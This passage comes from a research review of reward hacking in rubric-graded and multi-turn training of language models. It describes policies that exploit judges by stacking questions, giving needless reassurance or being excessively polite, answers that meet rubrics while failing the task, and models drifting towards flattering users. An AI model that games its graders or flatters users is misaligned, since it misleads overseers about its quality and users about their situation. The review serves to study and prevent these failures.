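Dropout leaves the missing criteria missing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find them before training begins. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about France checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method, RubricArmor, searches for such answers:

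1. A model writes a rubric from the question.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
3. A verifier checks that the answer gets full marks. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.
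5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew during the process, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

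They then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some leads were tiny. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, it raised the weakest policy's length-adjusted win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best other rubrics. The strongest policy's rate rose from 40.0% to 42.4% with RubricArmor and to 42.2% with the best other rubrics.

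RubricArmor needs several rounds of model calls for each rubric, although a trainer runs them only once. The dropout experiments tracked the training reward against an independent score, but Yang and colleagues didn't, so their evidence about hacking is indirect. GPT-4.1-mini judged the training and GPT-4.1 judged the results, and the two models may share some biases. The HealthBench-Hard results are better evidence, because physicians wrote the criteria and none of the training requests came from the test. RubricArmor had the highest average there for all three policies.

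### Failures that need several turns

A reward for visible progress adds problems that a single-reply test can't reveal, such as conversations that run too long. If a judge gives each ordinary turn 0.6, solving a problem in four turns adds up to 2.4, while stretching it to eight adds up to 4.8. Averaging the turn scores removes that incentive but creates one to add pleasant turns. A conversation with one pleasant turn (0.9) and one that delivers necessary bad news (0.3) averages 0.6, and two more pleasant turns raise the average to 0.75. Rewarding the change in the user's state is safer here because an extra turn that doesn't change it gets no reward.

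Policies have learned related habits in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy in simulated conversations and used the average score of its replies as the reward. The policy still learned to stack several questions in one reply and to phrase questions as lists of options, as it had when trained on single replies. Penalties aimed at such habits helped. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies exploited a 3-billion-parameter judge with needless clarifying questions, repeated reassurance that they had followed the conversation, and excessive politeness. A reward for suitable length stopped some of this but led to new exploits.

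Flattery is another plausible result when the reward depends on the user's mood, because agreement usually pleases people immediately. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models in simulated ten-turn conversations where users repeated requests and pushed back. The models tended either to drift towards telling users what they wanted to hear or to become coldly detached. A balance between the two is therefore hard to keep over many turns, but *FIGS* can't show that per-turn rewards caused the failure, because it tested finished models without varying their training.

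The claim that short-term relief conflicts with long-term help still rests mostly on argument. Suppose a user dreads a job interview. Telling them they can skip it may calm them immediately, while helping them prepare may make them more anxious for a few turns. A simulator that stops when the chat ends records the relief but not the lost job opportunity. Rewarding later turns as well helps only if the harm appears before the conversation ends. Measuring later harm would require following real users for days or weeks.

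### Checks that make a gain believable

The most basic check is to have a judge from a different model family, not used in training, score replies throughout the run. A constant bias in this judge shifts its whole score curve up or down but can't make the curve fall while the training reward rises. A bias whose effect grows as the policy's style changes can still distort the comparison. It also helps to have the judge score replies without the rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, because a judge using the training rubric would miss whatever the rubric leaves out.

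A judge not used in training can still share the training judge's biases. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy to follow instructions with a planted bias towards self-praise, its score on a separate instruction test fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a model compares replies to general requests, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. A policy trained without the planted bias scored 8.5 on Arena-Hard, lower than the one that had learned to praise itself.

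Mahmoud and colleagues describe another check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the trainer then measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write that way unprompted. During training, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the outside models' rubric scores and peaked within 100 steps of them. A trainer can use it to decide when to stop, but it can't reveal problems the rubric doesn't cover.

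When a simulated user supplies the reward, the policy also needs testing with a different simulator, because a simulator can favour its own model, as both simulators did in *EIBench*. Human raters are the strongest check on tone and helpfulness. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, human ratings showed little of the gain that appeared in the scores from five judge models. Raters can still miss errors in details they can't check, such as a fee.

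Tests on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics or coding, can show that training damaged other abilities, but they don't measure whether the model has started to flatter its users.

### Beyond the success rate

Even an accurate success rate can fail to show what a policy has learned. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write code, call software tools, query databases and cross a simulated frozen lake. Programs decide whether these agents succeed, so flattering a judge can't explain the results. The table shows how often a 4-billion-parameter model solved a task in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with the full number.

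| Task | Untrained, quarter | GRPO, quarter | Untrained, full | GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Coding | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Software tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Databases | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Training helped on every task when the agent had all its turns, but on none when it had a quarter of them. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the model before and after training in identical situations and compared 16 actions from each version. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of lake situations. After a deliberate mistake, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had made the model better at recovering from errors, but not at choosing individual steps. During training on the coding task, the reward for the final result rose by 0.331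 while the average quality of individual steps fell by 0.097.

Accurate step rewards reduced the problem on the frozen lake, where a program can calculate the exact value of every move. The software-tool tasks are closer to conversation because they have no such calculation. On those tasks, two methods designed to give finer credit did about as well as GRPO when turns were scarce.

Zhu and colleagues also tried BudgetMix, a method that needs no step rewards. They set a random turn limit for each group of attempts, from a tenth of the usual number to the full number, and told the agent how many turns remained. Averaged over four tasks, three algorithms and two model sizes, BudgetMix raised success by 7.5 points when the agent was allowed a quarter of the usual turns and by about 1 point when it was allowed all of them. A chat model would have a harder task, because customers rarely say how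 many more replies they will read.
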